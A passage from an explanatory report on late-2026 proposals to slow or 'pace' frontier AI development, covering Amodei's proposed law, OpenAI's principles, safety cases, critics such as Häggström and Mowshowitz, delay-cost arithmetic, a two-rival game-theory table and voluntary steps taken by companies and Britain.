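In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down if AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it, but they did not say that anyone should slow down yet. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers create AI above a specified level of capability.

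Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying how the models of that time might misbehave, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the first example, he believes the chance of learning from a delay was below the break-even point in 2023 and is now above it.

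On 30 November, Amodei made his proposal more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider policy of pacing. The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Under the pacing rule, regulators could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

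OpenAI published its own principles, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. The company proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

Engineers call such a demonstration a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An AI developer might have to make its case before a large training run instead of before release, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company. Requiring safety cases turns part of the demand for prior proof into a routine procedure, but the argument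 may be wrong, which is the same problem physicists had with colliders.

A strict requirement might stop development at the first threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A regulator who accepted this assessment could not honestly approve a safety case that relied on those techniques. A looser requirement would let developers proceed on arguments nobody could test.

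Thresholds also need a measure of capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, with other tests. It would base the first threshold on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It also objects that the framework would have a government centre develop these methods later with the companies the centre would be measuring, and warns that a federal law could displace state laws before the new system could work.

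Other critics question the motives behind the proposals or doubt their strength. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. His later outline would apply only to the leading companies, which partly answers that charge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, supports most of the five elements but thinks a company could meet the requirement for risk reports without becoming any safer.

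### Slowing down or stopping

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see their own hand. He says that slowing to 50 would not help and that the driver should stop.

Whether a lower speed helps depends on how far ahead the driver can see. A car at 50 km/h needs about 25 metres to stop, so a driver who can see 40 metres is safe at that speed and in danger at 90. A driver who can see less than a metre is in danger even at walking pace. Häggström's conclusion follows from how thick he assumes the fog is. People who favour a speed limit have to believe that some warning will come early enough for developers to stop. People in the critical-try debate disagree about this too.

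Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also criticizes Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day waiting period. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models will pass before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even that is an upper limit, because staff could keep using the previous model to work on the next one while they waited.

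Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get there first, because AI offers great benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain that belief, and asks whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would not, his opposition does not depend on the argument about authoritarian states.

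### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and any delay to a technology that speeds up medicine will have victims of the same kind. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A delay of three months would then cost 250,000 lives. With about 8 billion people alive, and counting only them, the delay would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by more than

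250,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.003%.

This is a low bar for a delay that researchers use well, and counting future generations would lower it further. But nobody can measure a change of 0.003% in such a risk, so someone could use the same calculation to justify one delay after another. Supporters of each new delay should be able to say what people will learn or build during it. The calculation also assumes that the delay has no other effect on the danger. Amodei thinks AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI, and a delay that held back defenders more than attackers could increase the risk.

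### Rivals who do not wait

More than one society may be deciding. The first example can be extended to two societies that face the same choice. If either adopts a dangerous technology, both suffer the loss of 20, but only once. Each society benefits only from its own use of the technology. The table gives the value to one society.

| | If the rival waits | If the rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
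| Wait | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Adopt now | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Waiting is better if the rival also waits. If the rival goes ahead, adopting is better, because waiting gives up a period of benefits without preventing the disaster. Each society wants to do what the other does, and should wait if it thinks the other is more than 45% likely to wait. Inspection can then be enough to keep both sides waiting, because neither wants to break the agreement if it can see the other keeping it. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company partly for this reason.

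The situation is harder if the first society to adopt wins an extra prize, such as a lasting military or commercial lead. Once that prize is worth more than about 1.2 when the technology is safe, each society prefers to go first whatever the other does. Inspection would then reveal cheating but not prevent it, so an agreement would also need penalties.

The size of the prize for AI depends partly on how much followers rely on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies waited six more months to release new models, Chinese companies would also get them six months later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink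 the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

This makes it less likely that a country that slows down alone will be overtaken, though it is one analysis and rests on rough estimates. Holding back releases, the option that best protects the lead, is also of limited use for safety. It does not slow the growth of capabilities inside a company, as the article acknowledges, so it offers little protection against a model that is dangerous before release.

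Companies in the same country face the problem too. OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on that risk, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

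### Steps taken since October 2026

As of early December 2026, developers' limits on their own speed were voluntary. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, although Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given such evaluators all the access they were promised. OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time so others can compare progress.

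In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. None of them limits how fast AI is developed, though independent assessment would help enforce such a limit. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. Anthropic's postponed training run is due to start about ten months before the summit.
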